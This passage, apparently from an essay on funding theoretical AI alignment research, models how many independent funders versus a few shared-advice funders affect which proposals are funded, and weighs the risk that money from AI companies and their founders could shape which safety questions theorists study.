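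With a hundred funders instead of ten in the third row, the share of good proposals that nobody funds would drop only from 36 to 35 per cent, because proposals rejected on shared advice would still be rejected. The chance that someone funds a worthless proposal would rise from 23 to about 52 per cent. If the ten funders relied on shared advice for a quarter of proposals instead of half, the share of good proposals left unfunded would fall to 20 per cent.

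The right-hand column shows what Lewars calls his most worrying objection, usually known as the unilateralist's curse. When many funders decide independently, a bad project gets funded if just one of them likes it. If ten proposals in a hundred are good, the single funder supports three good ones and four or five worthless ones, while the ten independent funders support nearly all the good ones and 36 worthless ones. In theoretical research, the harm is mostly wasted salaries, since a useless theorem rarely hurts anyone, so some donors might accept it. Independent judgment also takes more time, which is one good reason funders share reviewers. If ten funders each gave MIRI's agenda the 100 hours that Daniel Dewey did, they would spend 1,000 hours, more than half of one person's working year, on a single institute.

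The calculation also assumes that one acceptance is enough. That may be true for a theorist who needs $120,000. A larger group that needed grants from three of the ten independent funders would still fail 38 per cent of the time.

Ten funders with the same reviewers would have refused the same theorists as one funder, but they would have protected the theorists they accepted against the loss of a single donor. The people FTX left unpaid needed that protection. If each donor has a 10 per cent chance of dropping out in a given year for private reasons, a group with one donor has a 10 per cent chance of losing all its income. With ten equal donors who drop out independently, its chance of losing more than half its income is about 1 in 7,000.

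Funders appear divided over theoretical work. In 2025 Open Philanthropy advised people to propose almost anything but agent foundations, while SFF's recommenders gave Sam Eisenstat more than half a million dollars for it and the British government put it on its agenda. Open Philanthropy's refusal mattered far more than the others' support, because it alone had hundreds of millions of dollars to give to AI safety each year.

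### Money from AI companies

Lewars thinks that only Anthropic's and OpenAI's co-founders, the OpenAI Foundation and a trust connected with Anthropic could come to match Coefficient Giving. These donors made their money from AI, so theorists might go from depending on Dustin Moskovitz to depending on the companies whose products they are supposed to examine.

Wentworth describes how this could distort the research without anyone being dishonest. In his example, the head of an AI company wants to win the race but also needs a safety strategy, so he consults two respected thinkers. One believes alignment is so hard that racing is out of the question. The other's views are compatible with racing on a generous reading, so the company adopts those. A company that funded theory this way could influence which questions the field studies without interfering with any results. It might readily fund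 better debate protocols but be less interested in a proof that no known training method can make a system safe.

A theorist who relies on an AI company's model for proofs depends on that company even if a charity pays her salary. OpenAI is giving 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, but the results of 2026 came largely from models that outsiders could not use. OpenAI has also promised to support workshops where researchers will examine its manuscripts. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, worries that the companies' growing influence over scientific institutions could make research more unequal, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report.

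The best reply is that theorists already take money from AI investors. Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic, and nobody has shown that this changed which theoretical work they funded. Rival founders would at least disagree with each other, so a theorist would be less likely to offend a dozen of their foundations at once than to offend the one large funder theorists have now. Having more foundations would not protect theorists from a crash in AI shares, though, because the founders' fortunes would all fall together.

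Theory is also harder for a funder to bias than most advice a company could pay for, because a proof that passes Lean's checks is valid whoever paid for it. Funders can still influence which questions theorists study, but donors can reduce that risk through the terms of a grant. OpenAI denies having influenced the Alignment Project's awards, but several years' salary paid in advance, with no conditions on the subject, would protect a theorist better, because the company could do little if it disliked her next question.
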